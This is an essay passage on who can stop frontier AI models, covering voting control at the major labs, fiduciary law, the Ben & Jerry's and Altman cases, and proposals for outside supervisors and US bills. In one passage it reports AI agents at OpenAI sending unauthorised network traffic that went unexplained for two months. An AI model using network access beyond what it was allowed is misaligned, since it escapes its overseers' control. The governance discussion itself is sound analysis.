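The other three companies have no body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. According to Alphabet's 2025 filings, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the co-founders of Google, held just over half the votes at Alphabet, its parent company, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg held a majority at Meta through the same kind of shares. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX, which has absorbed the AI developer xAI, concentrated power with Elon Musk when it went public.

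Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires that, if a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, an internal governance body accept the case for its safety before general release. The framework doesn't specify how that body votes. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) commits the company to stopping development of a model that reaches its "critical" level of risk and to not releasing a model at the "high" level. Someone must still decide whether a model has reached either level.

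### No vote for those who could be harmed

| Decision | Published threshold | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general shareholder matters | More than half of votes | Four of the seven founders |
| Anthropic, changes to the trust's share (older charter) | 85% of votes or three separate counts, plus 75% of directors | Shareholders and directors together |
| OpenAI, removal of directors by other shareholders | Two thirds of votes outside the foundation | Investors and staff, for a third of the board a year |
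| OpenAI, halting a release | None found | The foundation's safety committee |
| Training or releasing a model at any of the five | None found | Mostly executives |

None of these companies appears to reserve a board seat or a vote for people its models could harm. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to consider the public, and some have relevant experience in health, security or public policy, but the public has no power to choose or remove them. Anthropic employees other than the founders have a class of stock with votes on limited matters. This gives some say to people who work close to the risks, but many of them also own shares and would lose money if the company held back a model.

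The law does little to constrain a board's decisions about a model. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. But Fried and Reiter point out that directors owe no duty to those people, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue the board for giving their interests too little weight. Shareholders can sue, but a board wins if it was informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that at least one person of sound judgement would approve.

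As a result, harm to outsiders affects the decision only if someone inside the company chooses to consider it. This harm is *E* in the formula for the best threshold, and for a widely used model it could exceed everything the voting members stand to gain. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in Head Topics, thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly.

### Can guardians do more harm than good?

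Fried and Reiter object to putting people whom investors did not choose in charge of a company's mission, because such guardians answer to nobody and have no financial reason to pursue the mission well. The guardians might therefore hurt investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever permanently enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls, although the board had tried to end those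 sales.

Their second example is OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors fired its CEO, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Gioino reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision within days. Most of the directors who had removed Altman left, and several researchers known for their concern about safety left later.

The employees had no votes, but they could block the decision because the company was worth little without them. The permanent members of the UN Security Council had similar leverage when they demanded their vetoes. A consortium should expect its lab's staff to have some influence over decisions even if it gives them no formal power.

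These two cases are weak evidence about votes on models. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had such guardians, and they acknowledge that the directors' real motives are uncertain. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. OpenAI's board publicly accused Altman of not being consistently candid, and Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. Firing a chief executive also gives staff a stronger reason to revolt than delaying one release would. But Fried and Reiter point out that blocking even a single model could backfire, because its engineers could take the project to a rival with no guardians.

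An older criticism predicts the opposite failure. Fried and Reiter summarise an argument in the Harvard Law Review that companies like these may inevitably drift toward profit. The companies need investors' money and their employees own shares, so both groups push against expensive caution. The guardians keep their formal powers but stop using them. Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause fits this prediction. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, but Fried thinks this matters little because the attorneys general still require a focus on safety.

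The kill switch, which lets investors remove trustees, makes trustees less likely to act recklessly but also less likely to block a profitable model. Fried and Reiter expect investors not to use it when humanity really is at risk. But investors would first have to recognise the risk, and the lab may be the only one with the evidence.

Anthropic has answered comparisons with OpenAI by saying that its structure is different. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, recalls telling worried investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. The directors who fired Altman had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, whereas Anthropic's directors must at least weigh them. This difference is a good reply to investors who fear a sudden collapse, but it gives people worried about drift toward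 profit more reason for concern.

### Giving an outsider the power to stop

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask labs to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for approving it?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the lab do if AI systems develop their successors too quickly for people to review them?

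A good account of who can stop a model would include a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop it that someone has used or tested. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can tell, no lab has described who outside the company can stop anything. OpenAI is a partial exception because state officials can act if its safety committee fails, but they have power over the company's governance and do not review each model.

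One proposal would place an independent supervisor inside each lab. Unlike the evaluators who already have inside access, the supervisor could block training runs above a set amount of computing, releases of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. All the labs would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no lab paid its own supervisor. Labs would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

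The power to stop a model is useful only if the warning comes in time. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Even a supervisor with full authority to stop the agents could have let them run for those two months.

The plan lets one person stop a model. A single supervisor who is right 70 percent of the time would wrongly stop 30 percent of safe models, compared with about 10 percent for a majority of nine equally good judges. That error rate is acceptable for a short pause, which does little harm, but relying on one person is a poor way to decide whether to abandon a useful model. The plan reduces the problem by sending concerns first to a senior person at the lab, then to its board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

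Rosenbacke and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this would work, and they give an example where a similar power failed. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over the bank Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. For now, they ask each lab only to record its decisions, name who holds each power, publish the building and checking times, and state in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step. A lab could do this alone, without revealing what its models can do.

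### Bills that would let the government block a model

A law could give the power to block a model to someone the lab cannot dismiss. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

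| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would change the default by keeping an advanced model unreleased unless the regulator approved it. If the agency could only block releases, a model would go out unless the regulator acted, so a slow or understaffed agency could let dangerous models through. But if approval is required, the same agency could hold up safe models for months.

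Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This standard could let through models that a well-informed board should refuse. If releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as withholding a safe one, even a 1 percent chance of danger is enough to justify blocking the release, but a government lawyer would struggle to persuade a judge that such a risk was imminent.

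Any of these powers would let a regulator veto a release even if the lab's directors had approved it unanimously. The veto would also be the first formal protection for many people with no vote at the company, because American voters can remove the politicians who oversee the regulator. People in other countries have no such power, and a government that wants its labs to stay ahead of foreign rivals may be reluctant to block a model whose harms would occur mostly abroad.
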